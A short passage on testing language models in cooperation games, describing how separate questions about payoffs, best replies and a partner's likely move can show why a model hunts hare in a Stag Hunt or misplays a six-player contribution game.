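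Asking for an explanation before the move can also change the move. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) avoids this in a game where six players contribute towards a shared target. It asks the model, in separate calls that are not part of the game, which of two complete strategies would earn more on average. The tester can then distinguish a model that misjudges the payoffs from one that judges them correctly but doesn't play the strategy that earns more.

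The same method suits the Stag Hunt. In separate calls, the tester can ask the model for the best reply to each of its partner's possible moves, the chance that the partner will hunt stag, and its own move. If a model playing with the payoffs in the main table gives both best replies correctly, puts the chance of Stag at 90% and still hunts hare, neither confusion about the payoffs nor distrust of its partner explains its choice. If it puts the chance at 60% and hunts hare, its move is consistent with its estimate, and the tester has learned how much it trusts its partner.
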